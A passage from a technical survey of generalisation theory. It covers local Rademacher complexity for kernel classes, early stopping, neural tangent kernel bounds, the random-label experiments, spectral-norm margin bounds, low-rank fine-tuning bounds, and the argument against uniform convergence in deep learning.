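A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs. It generates a space of functions consisting of weighted sums Σ aᵢk(xᵢ, ·) and their limits. The squared norm of a weighted sum is ΣΣ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), and k is a valid kernel only if this quantity is never negative. The hypothesis class is usually the unit ball, which contains the functions with norm at most 1.

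The norm often measures how rough a function is. *Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu, 2013) gives the example k(x, x′) = min(x, x′) for inputs between 0 and 1. The functions in this kernel's space satisfy f(0) = 0, and their squared norm is the integral of f′(x)². A function in the unit ball can therefore have a steep slope only over a short stretch.

The Gram matrix is an n × n table with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n for the n training inputs. Each of its eigenvectors is a pattern of values on those inputs. A function in the unit ball has a coordinate bⱼ along each pattern, with Σ bⱼ² ≤ 1. Its mean square on the sample is Σ λⱼbⱼ², where λⱼ is the j-th largest eigenvalue, so a function of norm 1 that lies entirely along pattern j has mean square λⱼ. Eigenvalues tend to be larger for smooth patterns than for rapidly oscillating ones. For the kernel min(x, x′)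 and evenly spread inputs, the eigenvalues fall in proportion to j⁻².

### Counting directions

The local Rademacher average at radius r is taken over the functions f with Σ bⱼ² ≤ 1 and Σ λⱼbⱼ² ≤ r. Let gⱼ be the coordinate of the random signs along direction j, scaled so that the correlation of f with the signs is Σ bⱼgⱼ. The average of gⱼ² is λⱼ/n. Bartlett and colleagues split this sum after the first h terms and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each part.

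In the first h directions they use the limit on the mean square, which keeps the average correlation below √(hr/n). In the remaining directions they use the limit on the norm, which gives √(Σ λⱼ/n) with the sum over j > h. Since √a + √b ≤ √(2(a + b)), the total is at most the square root of 2/n times hr + Σ λⱼ, again summing over j > h. The best choice of h is the number of eigenvalues above r, and the bound becomes

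√((2/n) Σ min(r, λⱼ)).

Each direction adds the smaller of r and its eigenvalue to the sum. For a linear model with d coefficients and all d eigenvalues above r, the bound is √(2dr/n), which matches the earlier formula for linear regression up to a factor of √2. A kernel class therefore resembles a linear model whose number of coefficients depends on the radius.

Mendelson had proved the same bound in 2002 with the eigenvalues of the kernel's integral operator under the true distribution in place of those of the Gram matrix. He also proved a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, for r ≥ 1/n and λ₁ ≥ 1/n. So under these conditions the sum over eigenvalues matches the local Rademacher average up to a constant factor.

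Suppose λⱼ = j⁻² and n = 10,000. The fixed point r solves r² = (2/n) Σ min(r, λⱼ) and is about 0.0054. Thirteen eigenvalues are larger than this, since 1/13² is 0.0059 and 1/14² is 0.0051. Those thirteen directions add 13 × 0.0054 = 0.070 to the sum, and the rest add 0.074. Multiplying the total of 0.144 by 2/10,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0054 again. The class behaves like a linear model with about 27 coefficients, although it has infinitely many directions.

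For the whole unit ball, the sum is Σ j⁻² = 1.645, which gives a bound of 0.018 at 10,000 examples. The local value is 0.0054, about a third of that bound. At a million examples, the local value is about a seventh of the whole-ball bound. These figures leave out the theorem's constants, and the factor of 705 in Corollary 5.3 would raise 0.0054 to 3.8.

The same calculation gives the rate for other kernels. If λⱼ is of order j^(−2α) with α > 1/2, about r^(−1/(2α)) eigenvalues exceed r. They contribute r^(1 − 1/(2α)) to the sum, and the smaller eigenvalues contribute an amount of the same order. Setting r² equal to this sum divided by n gives a fixed point of order

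n^(−2α/(2α+1)).

The exponent is −2/3 for α = 1 and −4/5 for α = 2. It approaches −1/2 as α falls to 1/2 and −1 as α grows. For Sobolev spaces on an interval, α is the number of derivatives the functions have, so smoother classes have faster rates.

Corollary 6.7 of the 2005 paper turns the eigenvalue formula into a bound on excess risk. It applies to the minimiser of the training loss over the unit ball, when k(x, x) ≤ 1 and the loss satisfies the conditions of Theorem 5.4. Half the difference between two functions in the unit ball is also in the unit ball, so a local set around the minimiser is at most twice as complex as a suitable local set around zero. With probability at least 1 − 6e^(−x), the excess risk is at most a constant times r̂* + x/n, where r̂* is no larger than

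h/n + √((1/n) Σ λⱼ), summing over j > h,

for any h from 0 to n. Choosing h = 0 gives the slow rate 1/√n. If the eigenvalues fall exponentially, a choice of h near log n gives a rate of log n/n. With λⱼ = e^(−j) and n = 10,000, for instance, the expression is 0.0076 at h = 0 and 0.0009 at h = 7. Eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are easy to compute, and Bartlett and colleagues suggest using the formula as a heuristic for choosing a kernel.

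### Early stopping

Corollary 6.7 assumes that the learner searches only the unit ball. Gradient descent on the training loss has no such restriction, and with enough steps it can fit the noise. Raskutti and colleagues showed that limiting the number of steps can replace the restriction.

In their setting, each output is yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) plus independent noise with standard deviation at most σ, and f* lies in the unit ball. Gradient descent starts from the zero function and minimises squared error. Each step of size α closes a fraction αλⱼ of the remaining distance between the fit and the labels along direction j, so after t steps it has closed a fraction 1 − (1 − αλⱼ)^t of the initial distance. The table shows this fraction for λⱼ = j⁻² and α = 0.25.

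| Direction | Eigenvalue | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 2% | 22% | 92% |
| 50 | 0.0004 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Gradient descent fits the large-eigenvalue directions first. Let η be the sum of the step sizes so far. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the fitted fraction of the direction with eigenvalue λⱼ is between half of min(1, ηλⱼ) and min(1, ηλⱼ). Training has therefore mostly fitted the directions with eigenvalues above 1/η and has fitted little of those far below it, so 1/η has the same function as the radius r.

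The labels in each direction contain signal and noise. Signal that training has not yet fitted adds at most 1/(eη) to the mean squared error, where e ≈ 2.718. Noise that it has fitted adds roughly σ²/n for each fitted direction. More steps reduce the error from unfitted signal but increase the error from fitted noise.

The stopping rule balances the two. Gradient descent stops just before the first step at which

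√((1/n) Σ min(λⱼ, 1/η)) > 1/(2eση).

The left side is the local complexity at radius 1/η, without the factor of √2. Training therefore stops when 1/η falls to the fixed point of 2eσ times the local complexity. *Early Stopping for Nonparametric Testing* (2018) states the rule, up to constants, as a comparison of 1/η with (σ/n) Σ min(1, ηλⱼ), where the sum is roughly the number of fitted directions.

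Raskutti and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the mean squared distance from f* at the training inputs is at most 4/(eη) at every step up to the stopping time. In the example with σ = 1, gradient descent stops after about 126 steps and the bound is 0.047, which is small enough to be useful, unlike the value of 3.8 above. The corresponding bound for new inputs has the same rate but an unspecified constant. Training for much longer must eventually increase the error, because the expected error for this kernel is at least of order σ²√η/n until it reaches a constant.

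The number of steps also limits the norm. With high probability, every function that gradient descent visits before the stopping time has norm at most 2, although the algorithm does not explicitly constrain the norm. The effective hypothesis space therefore lies in a ball of radius 2, and local complexity gives the right rate for that ball. Training to a perfect fit would remove this limit. If the Gram matrix had eigenvalues j⁻² for all 10,000 directions, completely fitting noise with σ = 1 would add about 33 million to the average squared norm, giving the predictor a norm of about 5,800. The complexity bound for a ball of that radius would exceed 100. At 126 steps, the noise adds only about 0.02 to the squared norm.

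Bühlmann and Yu earlier obtained optimal rates for early-stopped gradient descent, but their stopping time depended on the unknown f*. The newer rule requires only the eigenvalues and an estimate of the noise level. When the eigenvalues are of order j^(−2α), its error on new inputs is of order (σ²/n)^(2α/(2α+1)), which no method can improve by more than a constant factor.

Raskutti and colleagues tested the rule with the kernel min(x, x′), a V-shaped target and noise of variance 1. At n = 100, the error of gradient descent fell until about the twentieth step and then rose. They compared the rule with hold-out, which trained on half the data and stopped when the loss on the other half increased. Over 10,000 trials per sample size, the rule had lower average error than hold-out once n exceeded 50. This partly answers Blanchard and Massart's complaint that local complexity had little practical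 use. However, the rule relies on f* lying in the space of a known kernel, and Raskutti and colleagues acknowledge that hold-out may perform better when it does not.

A penalty on the norm has almost the same effect as early stopping. Kernel ridge regression minimises half the mean squared error plus ‖f‖²/(2ν), and fits a fraction νλⱼ/(1 + νλⱼ) of direction j. This fraction also lies between half of min(1, νλⱼ) and min(1, νλⱼ), so ν acts like η. Raskutti and colleagues prove error bounds of the same form for both methods, which explains why the two methods have similar error curves in simulations.

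### The neural tangent kernel

A neural network is not linear in its weights, but it is approximately linear near its starting weights W₀. For a small change in the weights,

f(W, x) ≈ f(W₀, x) + ⟨∇f(W₀, x), W − W₀⟩,

where the gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. If this approximation holds throughout training, the network is a linear model with the gradient as its list of input features. The corresponding kernel is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018:

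k(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(W₀, x), ∇f(W₀, x′)⟩.

Yang and Li (2024), in *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression*, study a network with one hidden layer of m units. Its output is

f(W, x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x),

where x includes an extra coordinate fixed at 1. The output signs aᵣ are random and stay fixed, and training changes only the vectors wᵣ. A unit is active on x if wᵣ·x is positive. It adds x·x′/m to the kernel if it is active on both inputs, and nothing otherwise. If θ is the angle between the inputs, a random unit is active on both with probability (π − θ)/(2π). As m grows, the kernel therefore approaches x·x′(π − θ)/(2π). For two inputs of length 1, it is 1/2 if they are identical and 1/6 if they are 60 degrees apart.

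Width keeps the linear approximation accurate. Each of the m units affects the output through a factor of 1/√m. If every unit moves by a distance of order 1/√m, the m small effects can still add up to a change of order 1 in the output. Training can therefore fit the data in a very wide network while each unit hardly moves. Most units stay active on the same inputs as before training, so the gradients and the kernel hardly change.

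Yang and Li apply essentially the same stopping rule to this network, using the neural tangent kernel instead of a hand-picked one. Let εₙ² be the fixed point for this kernel. They prove that, with high probability, after a number of steps of order 1/εₙ², the expected squared distance of the trained network from f* is of order εₙ². The kernel method itself has the same rate.

Yang and Li write the network at each step as a function in a fixed ball of the kernel's space plus an error that is small at every input. They then bound the local Rademacher complexity of the class of all such sums, which contains every function that training visits before the stopping time. Earlier proofs had to show that the network stayed very close to the kernel regression predictor, and they needed assumptions about the distribution of the inputs. Yang and Li require only that the inputs have a density and lie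 in a bounded region. The target f* must lie in a fixed ball of the kernel's space, which excludes many functions that the network could represent.

The most demanding assumption is that the number of hidden units is at least of order d^(5/2)/εₙ^25, where d is the number of inputs. If the inputs are uniform on a sphere and the hidden units have no offsets, the eigenvalues fall as j^(−d/(d−1)). For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the condition then requires more than 10²⁸ hidden units, ignoring constants. Some earlier results needed a width of order n²⁴, which is 10⁹⁶ for the same n.

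The gain from localisation is also small in high dimensions. The error rate on the sphere is n^(−d/(2d−1)), so the exponent is −0.526 for d = 10. For d = 784, the number of pixels in a 28 by 28 image, it is −0.5003, almost the same as the slow rate's −0.5. The eigenvalues may fall faster for real images, which are far from uniform on a sphere, but the fast rate depends on this.

Changing the training algorithm can change the kernel. Yang and Li (2024), in *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space by Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, multiply each gradient by a fixed matrix, which replaces every eigenvalue λⱼ with λⱼ^(s+2) for a chosen s ≥ 1. Small eigenvalues shrink the most, so fewer directions contribute to the complexity. With s = 1 and d = 10, the exponent of the error rate improves from −0.526 to −0.769, but only for targets f* concentrated in the leading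 directions. Earlier work proved the same exponent for ordinary gradient descent on such targets, up to a logarithmic factor, so most of the gain comes from the stronger assumption about f*.

### Deep networks for classification

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proves a fast rate for networks with L hidden layers, in which each hidden unit applies the ReLU function max(0, z). The inputs have norm 1, and the labels y are +1 or −1. Gradient descent minimises the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yf(x))), which is small when the output f(x) has the same sign as y and a large absolute value.

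The main assumption of Li and colleagues is that the neural tangent kernel separates the classes with a margin γ. This means that moving along a single unit direction in weight space improves the output on every training example at a rate of at least γ, to first order. Moving a distance of 2 log T/γ in this direction from W₀ gives a reference network with training loss at most 1/T, where T is the number of gradient descent steps. Li and colleagues show that gradient descent stays close to this reference network, so the weights remain in a small ball throughout training.

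The Rademacher complexity of the networks in this ball is of order 1/√n for fixed depth and margin. For a smooth non-negative loss, the generalisation gap is at most about the complexity times the square root of the training loss, plus the complexity squared. When the training loss is close to zero, only the squared term matters, and it is of order 1/n. For the same reason, Theorem 5.2 of the 2005 paper gives a fast rate when the best function in the class has zero loss.

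The resulting bound on the expected loss, averaged over the steps of training, is of order

L⁶/(nγ²),

up to logarithmic factors. Ji and Telgarsky had obtained 1/(γ²√n) for networks with one hidden layer. With γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, their expression equals 1, whereas 1/(γ²n) is 0.01. Taheri and colleagues had proved a rate of order 1/n for deep networks, but only for smooth activation functions and with a factor that grows exponentially with depth. Although L⁶ grows more slowly, it is still large. In the same example, three hidden layers raise the value from 0.01 to 7.3.

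Li and colleagues tested the rate on a problem where the label depends on only two of d coordinates. Here 1/γ is of order d, so the predicted error is of order d²/n. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 128 units, and the test error stayed at about 0.15d²/n as they varied n and d. The agreement is encouraging, but the experiment does not test the theorem under its assumptions, which include a width of at least order n³/γ⁸. For n = 64, the factor n³ alone is 262,144.

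### The limits of a fixed kernel

The regression results depend on stopping before the network fits the noise. In practice, training often continues until the network interpolates the data, and the norm calculation above shows how large the reachable set can then become. The classification result allows the training loss to approach zero, but it assumes that a kernel chosen before training already separates the classes.

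In all of these network results, training stays close to a fixed kernel, which depends on the architecture and the random starting weights but not on the labels. The hidden units compute nearly the same features at the end of training as at the start, so the bounds do not account for feature learning. In the experiment where the label depends on only two of the d coordinates, the starting weights are not biased toward any coordinate, and the bound grows as d².

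Yang and Li point out that even infinitely wide networks can learn features, depending on how the weights and step sizes scale with width. Later work, described below, builds kernels from the whole training path or uses the learned features directly in the bound.

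## Random labels in 2017 and the failure of whole-class bounds for networks

The kernel results cover networks that stay close to their starting weights. Without that restriction, a bound has to cover every function the network can represent. A 2017 experiment with random labels showed that this class is far too large for the guarantees described so far to be useful.

### Training on random labels

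In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on two versions of CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten categories. In the second version, they replaced every training label with a category chosen at random. The images, networks and training settings stayed the same. The paper appeared online in November 2016, but most authors cite the 2017 conference version.

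Two of the networks, small versions of Inception and AlexNet, are convolutional, so they apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The other two are fully connected, with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. The table gives accuracies without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
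|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks fitted nearly all of the random labels. Their test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing, because the labels were unrelated to the images. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. Networks also reached zero training error on images made of random pixels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks fitted the training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily toward 90% as the share of random labels grew.

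The result was similar on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and had a test accuracy of 0.11%. Zhang and colleagues did not adjust any training settings for the random labels.

Explicit regularisation does not explain the difference between the two versions. Data augmentation and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy on true CIFAR-10 labels from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on them. On ImageNet, the larger network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels when trained with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units. AlexNet, however, failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels when trained with weight decay.

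*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why these results conflict with the classical explanation. If the networks came from a simple effective class, their training and test errors would be close for any labels. Random labels force a high test error, so the training error would have to be high too, but in the experiment it was almost zero.

### Why the whole-class bound is vacuous

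The Rademacher complexity of the losses follows from the networks' ability to fit any labels. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and draw a random sign for each training image. The network whose losses best match the signs has loss 1 on every image with a plus sign and loss 0 on every image with a minus sign.

A network has these losses if it fits the true label of every image with a minus sign and a wrong label for every image with a plus sign, because it then makes errors on exactly the plus images. If the class can fit any labelling, it contains such a network for every sign pattern. The sum in the definition of Rademacher complexity then equals the number of plus signs, which is n/2 on average. Dividing by n gives a complexity of 1/2, the largest possible value for losses between 0 and 1.

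The bound in the first section adds twice this complexity, plus a confidence term, to the training error. For 50,000 images and 95% confidence, these additions total 1.005. The theorem therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 100.5%, which is vacuous.

The experiment fitted networks to only a few random labellings, but by Bartlett and Mendelson's 2002 result, fitting even one is strong evidence that the Rademacher complexity is near its maximum.

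Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer of n units and 2n + d weights can produce any n output values on any n distinct inputs with d coordinates.

1. Choose a direction in which the inputs have n different projections, and sort the inputs by projection.
2. Give each hidden unit a threshold, so that its output is zero below the threshold and rises linearly above it. Place the first threshold below the first input and each later one between two neighbouring inputs.
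3. Only the first unit is active on the first input, so set its output weight to give the desired value there.
4. On the second input, only the first two units are active. Set the second unit's output weight to correct the total, and continue in the same way to the last input.

Each new unit is inactive on all the earlier inputs, so it does not change the values already fitted. CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colours, have 2,352 coordinates, so the construction needs 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network above. However, it also needs 50,000 hidden units, so the evidence that networks with 512 units per layer can fit random labels comes from the experiment.

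The same problem affects any bound on the generalisation gap that depends only on the class, the images and the number of examples. Such a bound has the same value for true and random labels. Inception's gap was about 0.90 on random labels, so a valid bound must be at least that large for true labels too, although the gap there was only 0.14. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, generalise this into a requirement that a useful bound must depend on more about the dataset than its size. Uniform stability, which measures how much an algorithm's output can change when one example changes, also fails this requirement because its usual definition ignores the labels.

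### Counting parameters

The VC dimension of a network with piecewise-linear units, such as ReLU, is roughly its number of weights P multiplied by its number of layers L. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) proves that it lies between constant multiples of PL log(P/L) and PL log P. These bounds have the same order unless L is close to P, so there is little room to improve them.

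Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, calculated PL log P for fully connected networks with nine hidden layers, trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST. The table shows three of their seven networks. The fourth column gives √(d/n), the classical bound without its constant, calculated with their value for d.

| Width | Parameters | PL log P | √(d/n) | Measured gap |
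|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.0 million | 9.3 × 10⁸ | 124 | 0.0205 |
| 512 | 8.4 million | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 150 | 0.0186 |
| 4,096 | 115 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 596 | 0.0210 |

The bounds exceed the measured gaps by a factor of at least 6,000. The narrowest network would need 2.3 trillion images for √(d/n) to fall to 0.02. The faster local rate, d·log(n/d)/n, does not help either, because it requires more examples than the VC dimension.

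The bound can also grow while the measured gap shrinks. Li and Xu trained ResNets, convolutional networks in which each block adds a correction to its input, on CIFAR-10. As depth increased from 20 to 110 layers, PL log P grew 40-fold, while the measured gap fell from 0.075 to 0.058.

A cruder argument avoids VC dimension by counting functions. Chatterjee and Zielinski point out that if each weight has 32 bits, a network can represent only finitely many functions. The union bound then applies, with ln K equal to 32·P·ln 2. For the smallest network in the CIFAR-10 experiment, ln K is about 27 million, and the margin at 50,000 images is about 16. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take 1.3 billion images. The bound therefore gives a guarantee with enough images, but it doesn't explain why training works with 50,000.

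### Weight norms and margins

In the 1990s, well before the random-label experiment, Bartlett showed that a network with small weights could have a small generalisation gap however many weights it had. His bound was for sigmoid units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, and does not apply to the ReLU networks in the experiment.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound for ReLU and similar networks using spectral norms and margins. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The product of these norms across layers limits how fast a ReLU network's output can change with its input. The margin of an example is the output for the correct label minus the largest output for any other label.

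Let sᵢ be the spectral norm of layer i. Let bᵢ be the sum, over the units in that layer, of the distance between the unit's incoming weights and fixed reference weights, often zero. The spectral complexity of an L-layer ReLU network is

R = (s₁s₂⋯s_L) · (Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2).

For inputs of length 1, with high probability, every network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

error rate ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + C·R/(γ√n),

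plus a small confidence term. Here C contains constants and logarithms of n and the width.

The proof constructs a finite set of approximations that covers the set of networks, working one layer at a time. An approximation error in an early layer passes through all later layers, and each one can multiply it by up to its spectral norm, which is why the bound contains the product of spectral norms. A standard inequality converts the number of approximations needed into a bound on Rademacher complexity.

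The bound needs both the norms and the margin. Doubling every weight in a ten-layer ReLU network without offsets multiplies its outputs, and therefore its margins, by 1,024 but changes none of its predictions. A bound that depended only on the margin would still improve by the same factor. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses this kind of rescaling to show that an unnormalised margin bound is invalid. In the theorem above, R also grows by a factor of 1,024, so R/γ does not change.

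Unlike the VC bound, this bound can differ between true and random labels, because fitting different labels leads to different weights. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without regularisation and found that the product of spectral norms closely tracked the generalisation gap. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth. Margins divided by R were smaller for random labels than for true ones. On CIFAR-100, which has similar images but 100 categories and is much harder to learn, they were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Weight decay had no visible effect on the distribution of margins.

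The bound is too large. Li and Xu measured the spectral bound for their MNIST networks, including the margin, at between 2.1 × 10¹⁵ and 1.5 × 10¹⁶. Even using the smallest value as the dimension d in √(d/n) gives about 187,000. Ten layers with a spectral norm of 3 each are enough to make the product of the norms 59,049. The product assumes that every layer in turn stretches a vector as much as possible, which is rare for real inputs.

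In *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017), Neyshabur and colleagues derived a similar bound from a limit on how much small changes to the weights can affect the output. This bound also contains the product of spectral norms, so it has the same weakness for deep networks. Later work found that the norms, and therefore many of these bounds, can grow with the number of training examples.

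Comparing norms across methods can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a linear method that finds the smallest-norm solution. Preprocessing the images with wavelets, which pick out local patterns, reduced the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. The norm alone therefore ranks the two solutions incorrectly, although this is not a direct counterexample to a margin bound, which also depends on the size of the inputs.

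### Localising the full class

Repeatedly restricting the class to functions with low error shrinks the radius to d/n for a linear model, but the radius stops shrinking almost immediately if the class can fit any labels.

We again draw random signs, this time for the set of networks with training error at most r, where r is at most 1/2. About half the images receive a plus sign, and the set contains a network that makes errors on rn of these images and on no others. Its losses have correlation r with the signs, the highest in the set. The local average is therefore r, so restricting the set to radius r gives radius r again.

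Theorem 3.3 in the 2005 paper by Bartlett and colleagues uses the star-hull, so scaled-down losses count too. Suppose a network makes errors on a fraction p of the images, all of them with plus signs, and multiply its losses by a constant α of at most 1. The scaled loss has mean square α²p, which must be at most r, and its correlation with the signs is αp. The largest allowed α is √(r/p), as long as this is at most 1, and it gives a correlation of √(rp). This increases with p, so the best choice is to make errors on all the plus images, with p about 1/2. Apart from a correction that disappears as n grows, the local average is

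ψ(r) = √(r/2) for r up to 1/2, and 1/2 for larger r.

Solving √(r/2) = r gives the fixed point r* = 1/2. The table compares this function with the earlier section's linear model, where d = 100 and n = 10,000.

| Radius | Local average, linear model | Local average, any labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.224 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.071 |

For the class that fits any labels, ψ does not depend on the number of examples, so r* stays at 1/2 with more data as long as the network is large enough to fit any labels on the larger sample. With B = 1, the complexity term 6K·r*/B in Theorem 3.3 equals 3K. Since K must exceed 1, the error bound is above 3.

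This calculation measures the radius on the training sample. Measuring it on the whole distribution does not lower the fixed point if the class contains networks that misclassify selected training images and are right almost everywhere else. These networks have almost zero expected loss but can match any sign pattern on the sample. The local average is then about 1/2 at every positive radius, and the fixed point is again 1/2.

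Restricting the class to networks with small training loss does not separate those that generalise from those that memorise. Suppose we train one network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and another on the same images plus the 10,000 test images, with a wrong label on each test image. Since these networks can fit arbitrary labels, both can reach zero training error on the original 50,000. The first may have a test error of 14%, while the second is wrong on almost the whole test set. Any radius based on training loss that includes the first network therefore also includes the second.

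Centring the set on the best function f* instead of on zero loss does not help if distance still depends only on predictions for the training images. A class that can produce any output values on those images contains a function that differs from f* by √r times the random sign on each image. This function's mean squared distance from f* is r, and the difference has correlation √r with the signs. The fixed point of √r is 1 for any number of examples.

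The calculation rules out a useful bound only when the full class is localised by training loss or by squared distance between predictions on the sample. Smaller classes, or sets defined by distance in weight space or by margin, might still give one. In the kernel results, for example, gradient descent stayed in a ball of norm 2, and local complexity gave a good bound for that ball. A large fixed point also does not imply that the trained network generalises badly, as Bartlett and Mendelson's 2006 example showed.

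### Distance from the initial weights

A natural smaller set is a ball around the network's initial weights. Gradient descent often moves the weights a distance much smaller than their norm. The initial weights do not depend on the training data, so they are a valid fixed centre.

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer of m units. Suppose that training moves the incoming weights of unit j from wⱼ⁰ to wⱼ, and that vⱼ is the unit's final output weight. For a network with one output, they measure the change by a path norm,

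κ = Σ |vⱼ|·‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖.

A unit adds little to κ if it hardly moves or if its output weight is small. For inputs of length 1, the generalisation gap is at most of order κ/√n, up to logarithmic factors, plus a confidence term and a term for the output weights acting on the initial hidden units. The complexity of the moving units depends only logarithmically on the width m.

Earlier bounds multiplied the length of the whole change in weights, √(Σ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖²), by the length of the output weight vector. This product is never smaller than κ and can be much larger. If every output weight is 1/√m and only one unit moves, by a distance D, the product is D and κ is D/√m. With 2¹⁸ units, the product is 512 times κ. The spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky can also measure distance from the initial weights, but it adds up the distances that all the units move. When every unit moves equally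 far, that sum is √m times the length of the whole change.

Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of the set of ReLU networks whose weights are within a given distance of their initial values, if that distance is not too small. This bound matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor. A much better guarantee would therefore need a smaller set of networks or an argument that does not use the complexity of the whole set.

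They tested the bound by training networks to distinguish 1s from 7s in MNIST (13,007 examples) and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 (10,000 examples). The widest MNIST network had more than 200 million parameters. With all constants included, the bound stayed below 1 in every setting, and none of the earlier bounds in the comparison did. This is progress, since a VC bound for a network of that size would be far above 1. But each task had only two classes, and training stopped once the training error fell below 10% or after a fixed number of passes through the data. The networks did not have to interpolate, so the result does not settle the problem raised by the random-label experiment.

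### Low-rank fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adapts a network that has been trained on other data. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a d × d weight matrix W₀ and adds a correction BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. For d = 4,096 and r = 8, this reduces the number of adjustable weights from 16.8 million to 65,536. The set of networks that LoRA can produce is much smaller than the full class and has the pretrained weights as its natural centre.

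Arunan J (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, applies the 2005 theory to this set. The number of small balls needed to cover it grows like that of a class with about rd parameters. Under the theorem's assumptions, the excess risk of the correction with the lowest training loss is at most of order

rd·log n/n.

One assumption is that the best correction has rank at most r. Another is that the excess risk near that correction grows like the squared distance from it. This curvature supplies the variance condition. Without the curvature, only the slow rate √(rd·log n/n) remains.

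Arunan J also fine-tuned the language models DistilBERT and RoBERTa in 168 training runs on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence. In all three combinations of model and task, the validation loss fell and then rose as the rank increased. The rise was statistically significant in two of them. This agrees with the prediction that unnecessary rank increases the error, but it does not test the size of the bound.

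The bound is still large for typical settings. With d = 4,096, r = 8 and 10,000 examples, rd/n is about 3.3 before the logarithm and the constant, and the constant includes a factor of 32,768. Fast rates are useful here only when rd is well below the number of examples, but even the small set of corrections has more than six adjustable weights per example.

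## The 2019 argument against uniform convergence and the replies

Balls around the initial weights and sets of low-rank corrections still contain many functions that training would never produce. The smallest set one could fix in advance contains only the functions that the algorithm outputs on typical samples. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) described problems in which a uniform guarantee is nearly vacuous even over this set, although every function in it has a tiny test error. Other researchers replied that weaker forms of uniform convergence can still explain why such functions generalise, and proved this for some linear regression problems.

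### Norm bounds and the size of the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter began by measuring how existing bounds change with the number of training examples n. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST with stochastic gradient descent, using one example per step. Training stopped when the network classified 99% of the training examples correctly with a margin of at least 10. They then computed two bounds based on spectral norms, including the one by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky.

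| Quantity | Change with n | Effect of 16 times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) | falls to 30% of its value |
| Distance from initial weights | at least n^0.4 | grows 3-fold |
| Product of spectral norms | n | grows 16-fold |
| Both bounds | n^0.68 | grow 6.6-fold |

Even a VC bound falls as 1/√n. The spectral bounds also contain this factor, but the norm term in their numerators grows faster than √n, so the bounds increase with n.

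Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks from the same initial weights on two independent samples, and the distance between the two trained networks also grew with n. Any ball that contains the typical trained networks must therefore grow with n, even if its centre is better chosen than the initial weights. But the networks on the straight line between the two all had the same test error as the endpoints, so the growing distance had no visible effect on performance.

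The bounds improved with larger batches. With 32 examples per step, they fell as n^(−0.23), while test error fell as n^(−0.44). For a network with one hidden layer of 50,000 units, they fell only as n^(−0.066), while test error fell as n^(−0.35). With the training set fixed at 16,384 examples, increasing the batch size reduced the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, although test error rose slightly. The bounds therefore grow with n only in some settings, but they failed to track test error in all of these experiments.

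### The smallest set that covers the algorithm

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem was uniform convergence itself, not a poor choice of norm. To test this, they defined the tightest uniform convergence bound that any analysis of a given algorithm could achieve.

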